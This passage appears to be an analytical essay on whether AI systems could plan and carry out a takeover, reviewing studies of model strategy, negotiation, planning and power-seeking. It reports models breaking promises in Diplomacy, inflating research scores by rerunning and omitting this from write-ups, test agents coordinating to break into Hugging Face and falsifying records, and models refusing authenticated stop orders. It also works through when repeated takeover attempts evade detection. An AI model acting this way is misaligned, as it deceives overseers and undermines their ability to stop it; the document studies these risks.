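An AI system therefore found most of the useful divisions, which weakens the objection that people must always supply them. But it had samples of the real tasks to study, and the researchers could check whether its suggestions raised the score. It would have no such samples or checks when planning a takeover, although it might still borrow a division from a task it thought was similar.

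### Dividing the library's problem

Some of the librarian's work suits such a harness well. Each of the two million volumes needs a rescue priority and a type of crate. The harness could split the catalogue into 2,000 lists of a thousand volumes and give each list, with the conservation manual, to a separate copy of the model. No copy needs the others' results. A program can then add up the crates, sort the volumes by priority and fill the trains. The same method would work for twenty million volumes with ten times as many calls.

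The negotiations look just as easy to divide, with one copy for each ministry. Suppose the copy negotiating with the transport ministry gets four trains a day from the fifth day onward. That allows twenty-four trains before the flood, four more than the library needs. In return, the copy agrees that the trains will run only at night, when no passengers are on the line. The copy negotiating with the defence ministry gets the depot and agrees to unload only by day, when the guards are on duty.

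Each copy has done well in its own negotiation and made a concession that seemed harmless. Together the two concessions ruin the move, because trains that arrive at night must wait until morning to unload, and by then they are blocking the line that the transport ministry wants back for passengers.

A better harness would have each copy report its concessions to the other before agreeing. That would catch the clash over night trains, but it would also change the bargaining. Once the defence ministry learns that the library has committed to running at night, it can ask for much more in return for night guards. The copy negotiating transport might then want to reopen its agreement, which would change what the other copy should offer. The ministers may also talk to each other between rounds. Each copy would then have to follow both negotiations and guess what each side knows about the other,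 so it would no longer have the short, familiar task that made the harness reliable.

The librarian could give both negotiations to one copy, which would probably make sense with two ministries. With ten parties, there are 45 pairs of agreements that might clash, and a single copy handling all ten negotiations would again be doing one long task. Merging separate branches of work was also the hardest kind of combination for the models in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, even though nothing in those problems reacted to what the model did.

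A plan against people who resist would include both tasks that are easy to split into separate parts and tasks that are hard to split. Reading and summarizing documents is easy to split whatever the purpose, and a harness could do it on a scale that no human conspiracy could match. Winning people's cooperation is hard to split because people compare what they have been told, and two promises that work separately may fail once the people who received them have talked. Opponents could make it even harder by encouraging people to compare.

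## How models do in tests of strategy, negotiation and logistics

Researchers mostly test strategy and negotiation in games and simulations. These tests resemble a power-seeking plan more than string functions or number puzzles do, because other players react to what the model does. But the scores depend heavily on each game's rules.

### Strategy in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete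 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude won most often overall, but the results changed sharply when a scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

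GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. It became far more aggressive when there was a deadline, and opponents that had learned to expect restraint were unprepared. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11, but it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve and lost to a sudden escalation.

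These percentages come from very few games. Randomly shuffling GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses would leave it with no wins in the four games without a deadline about 3% of the time. The two reversals also come partly from the same games, because Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. Each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the scenario's other features.

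The models often did something other than what they had signalled. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their signals 72–75% of the time, and Gemini only 50%. When Claude acted mildly, it matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its most aggressive ones went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later, and some of Claude's written reasoning fits this. But part of the pattern comes from how Payne sorted the turns, which was by the action taken. Any player whose signals and actions sometimes differ will tend to exceed its signals on its most aggressive turns, even without such a strategy.

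Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all actions. The lack of concessions is partly due to the rules, which gave territory to whichever side acted more aggressively, in proportion to the gap. A concession therefore brought an immediate disadvantage and no guaranteed benefit. For the same reason, winning partly measures willingness to escalate. The library case has different incentives, since each ministry will help only if it gets something in return, so Payne's game can't show whether these models would make a concession when it benefits them.

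### Strategic skill or strategic reading

Cold War strategists wrote a great deal about threats, bluffing and escalation, and the models were presumably trained on much of it. Payne considers the objection that the models were simply matching the game to the Cold War, but points out that each model played both sides and kept its own style on both. The same briefing also produced three very different styles, and some games escalated in ways that no Cold War crisis did.

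This is good evidence against the view that the briefing determined how the models behaved, but weaker evidence that they weren't imitating strategic writing. That writing includes work by cautious diplomats, hawks, and theorists who recommend seeming irrational, and a model could pick up one of their styles in training and use it whichever side it played. Payne also thinks the models' abilities probably come from human writing, including the strategic literature.

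The forecasts are better evidence that the models did more than recite, since no book describes how GPT-5.2 will behave in this game. On a scale up to 1,000, when there was no deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But a forecaster can do fairly well by expecting each opponent to keep behaving as before, and the largest errors came when GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour near a deadline.

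Payne gave the game a historical flavour so that models could draw on what they knew. Payne says a setting with no historical echoes would test whether models can reason strategically about situations absent from their training, which is the test needed to address the distance objection. The simulation shows that models can apply strategic ideas to new opponents in a setting that people have written about extensively.

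### Promises and orders in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then submit their orders at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. An attack often needs a neighbour's support, so success depends on both strategy and negotiation. Meta's system Cicero reached human-level play in 2022, but its developers trained it on human games and joined its language model to separate planning software.

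Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested whether general models could play Diplomacy without special training. Their harness described the board in text and listed every legal move. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Even small models could complete games, and larger ones generally scored higher, though the game engine rejected 6–14% of their orders as invalid.

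The wording of the prompt greatly affected the results. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the basic prompt and 9 of 10 after the researchers told it emphatically to attack. A test that uses only one prompt can therefore badly underestimate a model's ability.

Duffy and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare what four models promised with the orders they gave immediately afterwards, in eight games per model.

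| Kind of promise | Share broken, from the most to the least reliable model |
| --- | --- |
| To stay out of another player's way | 10–30% |
| To defend or not to attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's units | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit their freedom and broke the most limiting ones. Some of these models may instead have been trying to keep their word and failed to turn an agreement into the right order. A player can stay out of the way by doing nothing, but supporting someone takes a correctly written order, and general models often got support orders wrong. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The figures therefore don't distinguish deliberate betrayal, which would be evidence of strategic skill, from a botched order, which would be evidence that a model had failed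 to connect its negotiating with its planning.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) first used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from about 4,000 online games between people. Players who used any of the tactics tended to gain more territory that game year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with these gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, and players who are doing well may simply have more allies to write to.

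The researchers then had three small models write replies at 1,000 points in the human games. The model whose tactics differed most from people's was a version of Llama with extra training in reasoning, mainly for mathematics and code. It fell furthest short in discussing moves and sharing information. This hints that practice on problems with checkable answers doesn't automatically make a model negotiate like a person. Further training on messages from successful human players brought all three models closer to human style. But Li and colleagues did not have the models play any games to the end, so the study can't show whether negotiating more like a person would have helped them win.

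### Deals that don't deliver

A negotiator can secure every agreement it wants and still gain little. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates the consequences of each deal. Six countries bargain once a year over tariffs and shares of each other's trade. A program rejects impossible terms, turns the rest into policy, and delivers goods each quarter, up to what exporters can produce. After five years, each country gets a score based on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether it met its supply targets.

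| Agent | Proposals agreed | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model that reasons step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, the researchers' own agent | 85% | 68.8 |

The researchers conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to what a deal is worth. This is true of the size of the differences between the five agents, but not of their ranking, which is the same on both measures. The step-by-step model reached agreement five times as often as the random agent, but its score was only about 50% higher.

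Some talks ended with friendly language about market access but no terms the program could apply. In others, the terms were valid, but the exporter could not produce enough to fulfil them. The librarian would have the same problem after persuading the transport ministry to run four trains a day to a depot that can unload only three.

TACTIC adds planning, a profile of each opponent and a record of how earlier deals turned out to a language model, without changing the model itself. Over 20 consecutive games, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that kept no memory between games also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2, perhaps because the later games happened to be easier. The eight-point difference between the final scores is therefore a fairer estimate of how much experience helped than the full 15-point rise.

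This gives some support to the feedback objection, because the agent did better when it could learn from results. But it needed only 20 games to improve noticeably, far fewer than a chess program needs, though still more than the number of real attempts a takeover would allow. All the language-model agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do. The researchers also designed both the test and its winning agent.

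Some business simulations combine similar skills. Kong and colleagues mention CoffeeBench and Magentic Marketplace, which simulate trade over time in a supply chain or a marketplace. They say such tests mostly score outcomes such as profit or market welfare. Profit is a useful measure of combined skill, because good bargaining earns nothing if the goods arrive late. But you can't tell from a low profit whether the model bargained badly, ordered the wrong stock or failed to connect the two.

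### Working out what the problem is

In American military planning, mission analysis is the step in which a staff reads its orders, intelligence reports and lists of available forces, and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models on this step in *MA-Bench*. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs the models had to produce.

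The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the requirements right. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear how good that score is. A human planning team takes a week or more to write a brief, whereas the models were limited to 3,000 words and each wrote at least three briefs per crisis.

Of these tests, this one compares parts and wholes most directly because the experts sorted its requirements by how a planner would reach the answer.

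| Where the answer comes from | Average pass rate | Equivalent in the library case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One document states it | 58% | The railway offers two trains a day |
| The planner must join facts | 49% | Moving the collection takes twenty trains |
| The planner must infer it | 33% | The ministry has to relent by the end of the sixth day |

Every model showed the same decline. Scores fell by an average of nine percentage points when models had to join facts, and by another 16 when they had to make inferences. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 listed an opponent's weaknesses in one section and recommended a relevant measure in another, but never explained how the measure would affect the weaknesses.

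The models were much better at describing a situation than at anticipating what it would require. They met 72% of the requirements about constraints, but only 38% of those about future decision points and 31% of those about the information a commander would need to make those decisions. They met 41% of the requirements about forces and resources, the part closest to logistics.

At least 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The brief reads well but, like the memo that advised the librarian to secure rail capacity, would be of little use to anyone who had to act on it. The word limit explains some of the omissions, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about eight points out of 100 when the researchers removed the limit.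 Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help. In each brief, the models also made three to five of the mistakes that the experts had anticipated, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

These results bear on the claim that a model can combine its knowledge for a goal that no text describes. The crises were new, but published military doctrine explains what a mission analysis should contain, and the prompt listed all twelve steps. Even with a good outline, the models left out much of what mattered. A model planning to take power would have no established doctrine showing what a complete analysis should include.

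### Testing a plan before using it

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, compared two ways of planning a simulated military operation. In one, a language model wrote the whole plan in a single step. In the other, a harness divided the work into four stages: proposing several routes, running each one forward in a quick simulation, coordinating the units, and checking the plan against the rules. Single-step plans succeeded 72% of the time, and plans from the full harness succeeded 86% of the time. The paper describes this 14-percentage-point difference as a 19.4% improvement, which is relative to the single-step rate.

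Checking in simulation accounts for only part of that gain. The harness succeeded 77% of the time without the simulation stage, 73% without the coordination stage and 65% without the route stage. The last of these rates is lower than the rate with no stages at all, so dividing a problem badly can produce worse results than not dividing it.

Those comparisons used an opponent that could not predict the planner's movements. In another test, Huang and colleagues gave the opponent a model trained to predict them, and plans by two general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, succeeded 4 to 12 percentage points less often. Many plans still worked, even though the planning side had to follow its original plan exactly.

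Reading a plan was a fairly good but incomplete substitute for simulating it. A language model ranked seven plans on paper and correctly picked the best and the worst. It ranked another plan fourth, but that plan did badly against an opponent that responded and finished sixth, where human experts had also placed it. Seven plans are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a model may overrate a plausible plan for the same reason people do.

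The simulation was a flat map with a few rules, so the planner could test its ideas there with little effort. A model planning to take power could check train logistics this way, but not how ministers would respond in a negotiation.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

No model took all of these tests, so we can't tell whether the model that is best at strategy is also best at negotiation. But four tests each let us compare one part of the task with a result that depends on several parts.

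| Test | One part | Several parts together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear crises, Payne | GPT-5.2 forecast its opponents almost as accurately as Claude | Without deadlines, GPT-5.2 lost every game against other models and Claude won every one |
| Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues | Without negotiation, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points | With negotiation, the lead was 0.65 points, which could easily be chance |
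| Trade talks, Kong and colleagues | A model got 75% of proposals agreed | It scored 57.1, against 68.8 for an agent with extra planning and memory |
| Mission analysis, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Models reported 58% of the stated facts that the experts required | They made 33% of the required inferences |

In each case, success at one part of the task was a poor predictor of success at the whole task. But only some of this is a failure to combine skills. GPT-5.2 may have been unwilling, rather than unable, to act on its forecasts. It often recognized in its written reasoning that opponents were exploiting its restraint, and held back anyway. Payne suspects that its training had taught it to avoid escalation. Its record under deadlines supports this, because it won six games out of eight, which a model that couldn't combine forecasting with action would not have done.

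The Diplomacy result may have a similar explanation. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 formed better alliances than Kimi-K2 and then held back from taking its allies' territory. If so, o3 was combining negotiation with strategy, but in a way that limited its conquests. A model that betrayed allies more readily, or o3 with a different prompt, might have used those alliances to win.

Mission analysis gives the clearest evidence that the models fail to make connections, because they had no obvious reason to hold back. They made a third of the required inferences and met 57% of the requirements that the experts considered critical. These scores show that models can do more than repeat what they have read, but they are too low for a plan that depends on dozens of such judgements, since errors compound over many steps.

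### Listed moves, model opponents and model graders

Most of these tests gave the models a list of possible actions. Payne's players had 30, the Diplomacy harness listed every legal order, and the trading countries could change only a few kinds of policy. The models never had to think of an unlisted move. Coming up with the librarian's conditional promises, for example, is much harder than picking them from a list. Mission analysis had no such list, and leaving things out was by far the most common fault there. Tests with listed moves therefore probably make models look like better planners than they are.

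The rules also stayed the same throughout each game, whereas a real seizure of power would disrupt the rules. When the rules are fixed, a model can win by discovering what they reward, without understanding the situation they represent. In Payne's game, for example, a player could win by always escalating further than its opponent.

In the simulations, the opponents were programs or other models, which may have weaknesses that people lack. Duffy and colleagues set up a Diplomacy position in which every other power was hostile to Turkey, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. A small model, Mistral-Small, played all the other powers. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey shifted attitudes more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary method, but few human diplomats would fall for it. People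 have other weaknesses, such as vanity and fatigue, so a model that does well against other models could do better or worse against people.

GPT-5.6 also graded the mission analysis briefs, without seeing the documents behind them. Four military planners split evenly on 26 of 190 verdicts, and GPT-5.6 agreed with their majority on 78% of the rest. Grader models from two other companies ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so the choice of grader probably did not matter much. The list of requirements may matter more, because a model would get no credit for noticing something important that the experts had missed, and a plan that nobody has written down might depend on such an idea.

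## Whether a plan can be sound without practice or checking

AI systems now solve famous mathematical problems by combining ideas that people had never put together. A sceptic can accept this but argue that combining ideas works only where somebody can tell good results from bad, and that nobody can do this in advance for a plan to take power. Mathematical answers can be checked, which lets developers reward a model's good answers in training and lets users discard bad ones later.

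### A geometry problem and some number theory

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart, as the technology site The Decoder explains it. Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. In that grid, the number of such pairs grows barely faster than the number of points.

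A grid does fairly well because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If neighbouring grid points are 1/√65 apart, a move of one step along one axis and eight along the other covers exactly one unit, as does a move of four and seven. Each point therefore has 16 partners at that distance, counting every order and direction. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying it by another suitable prime, 17, gives 1,105 and doubles the number of partners to 32. But each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid needs many more points before the extra partners fit inside it.

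Mathematicians can treat the grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Each suitable prime splits into a pair of factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and different choices of one factor from each pair produce the different partners. According to OpenAI, the model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems with richer symmetries. In the outline given in Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, each chosen prime splits completely in a system of degree *f* and provides *f* pairs of factors instead of one, so a few small primes offer far more choices.

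Higher degrees also require more points, so the geometric half of the argument works only if the arithmetic half supplies number systems with the right properties. Number theorists already had tools for proving that such systems exist, but OpenAI says the connection between these tools and distances in the plane came as a great surprise. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, presents a shorter proof that they verified themselves and attributes its crucial ideas to three earlier groups of mathematicians, "at least in retrospect". Nobody had found the combination in 80 years, though experts could identify its parts once they had seen it.

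This is strong evidence that a model can combine its knowledge for a goal that no text describes. The two halves constrain each other, as the parts of a plan do. The model also didn't need to practise on this problem in the world. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the result came from a straightforward query.

OpenAI's proof is much weaker evidence about plans that nobody can check. A model can look for errors in a proof while writing it, and a mathematician can find the faulty line in a bad proof without waiting for anyone to react. A hundred failed proofs would have used up only OpenAI's computing time. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* compares RL on verifiable answers to selection, in which a model varies its attempts and training keeps those that work. The paper argues that this produces new knowledge, not only recombined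 training text. If so, the model needs the checker to go beyond what it has read.

Checking results quickly doesn't guarantee new ideas, though. The company Prime Intellect gave several models a research task with rapid feedback and no internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The components that worked best all resembled ones in published work.

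### When checking is slow or noisy

Research on training methods has scores too, but each one takes an expensive experiment and depends partly on chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat.

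On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. If a useless change gives scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Both models' reasoning included the point that reruns would inflate the scores, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Repeated attempts would not work against a sound proof checker, because it rejects a false proof every time.

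Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably read the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it after several bad experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so a lack of new ideas can't be the only reason the earlier models failed. Models can also have trouble carrying out an idea they already know.

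Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per paper and separate funds for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' version as if for a leading conference.

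The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the human authors' but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 40 hours of exploration and stopped after five.

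The agents had some way to check their work. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft, accepted none, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools. Finding the error in a rejected paper is harder than finding the wrong line in a failed proof, because the paper may have gone wrong in any of a hundred decisions made over six days. The agents needed to know which decision to undo, but the reviews listed the most damaging flaws among many minor ones.

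Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, although they can't rule out that the AI reviewer would have rejected any paper. The sample was only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this weakness an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether AI progress depends on overcoming it. A takeover might not require overcoming it either, if a crude plan would be enough.

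Models are improving at work that people have to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier, smaller attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task. The tasks differed, so the results don't give a rate of progress, but they make it unlikely that work people have to grade is permanently beyond language models.

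### Which parts of a plan can be tested

| Task | How someone finds a mistake | Main cost of a failed attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disproving a conjecture | Reading the proof | Computing time |
| Inventing a training method | Running experiments with noisy scores | Thousands of dollars |
| Writing a research paper | Asking experts, after days of work | A wasted week |
| Taking power | Seeing how people react | Discovery |

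Many parts of a power-seeking plan would be easier to check than the whole. In the library case, the librarian can count the trains on paper, send one early to see how quickly the depot unloads it, and rehearse the meeting with a colleague playing the transport minister. A model could calculate the number of trains and rehearse the meeting with a copy of itself. But checking each part separately would miss clashes between parts, such as trains that run only at night and guards who unload only by day.

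The librarian can't rehearse how the whole country will react to the news that its national library is moving. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why such reactions are hard to predict, even for someone who knows a lot about the people involved. Suppose each of 100 townspeople will help carry books to the station once enough others have joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on. All 100 turn up. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first turns up. A simulation with that small error about one person would predict 100 volunteers when only one would come.

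Few real crowds are so finely balanced. But someone planning to take power would need to predict whether officials and soldiers would obey, and each would be watching the others. People may not know in advance what they would do, and those who do know have reason to hide it.

Searching through more plans leaves the simulator's errors in place and can make them more harmful. Suppose a model simulates 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates of their chances of success have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The plan that looks best will appear about 16 points better than it is. The model would choose the plan whose chances its simulator overestimated most, much as Sol and Fable 5 reported their luckiest runs.

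Success is still possible. About half of recorded coup attempts succeeded, even though no plotter could simulate how a country would react. A planner can choose steps that work under many different reactions and accept the remaining risk. But the plotters usually knew the officers they were relying on, and they acted when they thought people would go along.

### Learning during the attempt

A planner could start with a rough plan and correct it as results came in, as Cortés did after he landed. This works best when early steps reveal a lot and are easy to undo. If the librarian sends a train on the first day, the depot's unloading limit becomes clear in time to ask for more trains, whereas discovering it on the seventh day would be too late.

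The research agents had trouble with this kind of correction. Kirgis and colleagues found that both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the following days. They also finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. The agents had no opponent in their experiments, whereas people who noticed an attempted takeover would be learning from the same events as the planner.

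Copies of a model could make many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and failures have no consequences, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Now suppose that each failure has a chance *q* of leading people to stop all further attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

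With *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, this is only about 5%, even if the copies could otherwise keep trying forever. If *q* is 1%, it rises to about 50%. Repeated attempts are therefore a good substitute for practice only when people don't notice failures or don't act on them, as in mathematics, where nobody shuts down a model for a bad proof and *q* can be ignored.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually received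 tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them.

The agents organized themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work traceable to this organizer. The agents developed rules for pausing and vetoing work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes one agent that handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget was running out.

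In effect, the agents had built a harness for themselves. This is good evidence that models can divide a large job, share what they learn and change their approach over several days without a script. It also shows how running many copies of a model can partly replace practice, since one agent's failed experiment could inform hundreds of others. It would have been hard to predict this from small tests in which a single model combines two or three skills.

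But the attack grew out of smaller projects, so it isn't evidence that any agent planned all of it in advance. The test asked the agents to break into software, where an attempt often works or fails immediately. The agents mainly had to coordinate with other agents that wanted the same thing, which is much easier than winning over people who have reasons to refuse. And they were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting control over anyone.

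Much of their work also rested on the false belief that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they had found in the first few hours. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around it. They were well organized and technically capable, but they apparently never found out that their central assumption was wrong.

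The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand long records. They also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated. Some activity is missing from their data, so they may have underestimated how well the agents planned.

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, which gave investigators a lot to study. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". If later agents hide their failures better, *q* will fall, and visible mistakes will protect people less.

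### What models do when nobody asks

The break-in does not show how often models seek power in ordinary work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a simulated computer system. The models did routine jobs, such as setting up user accounts, that they could complete without extra access. The study counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what its task required. This definition includes acts as minor as a model giving itself an extra permission, so it is far broader than planning for lasting control.

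A separate judge model flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of 2,800 tasks. People confirmed 40 of the 51 flagged cases, which lowers the rate to about 1.4%. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.56%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. However, Gemini often seems to have been confused rather than seeking power. It could see the names of later tasks in its queue and sometimes started on them without instructions.

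The researchers also told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain privileges, expand its role and keep going when told to stop. The judge then flagged all 40 runs. Gemini could readily do things it seldom did unprompted, so a low rate of power-seeking is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability. But because the instructions asked for simple actions, the result doesn't show that Gemini could plan a takeover.

The low rate of power-seeking doesn't include refusals to stop, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately. During some runs, they sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, ordering it to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Claude usually argued that the alert was a trick because it came from a user and not from the system. That may be sensible caution about impostors, but any refusal would be a problem for an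 owner who urgently needed to stop the model.

The study has other limits. The tasks were short, with at most 25 turns each, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was one of the models under test. The researchers checked only a sample of the cases the judge had labeled harmless and assumed the rest were harmless.

Power-seeking was also much more common when tasks were hard. Models that needed 16 to 20 turns showed it 8.7% of the time, against 1.0% for those that finished within five. This fits the Hugging Face case, where impossible tasks first led agents to look for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents that communicated in that case were only a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. But once a few found a way to talk, others could find and join them, so the rate for agents working alone would have poorly predicted what the group did. SysAdmin would be more informative if it included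 some impossible tasks and let the models exchange messages.
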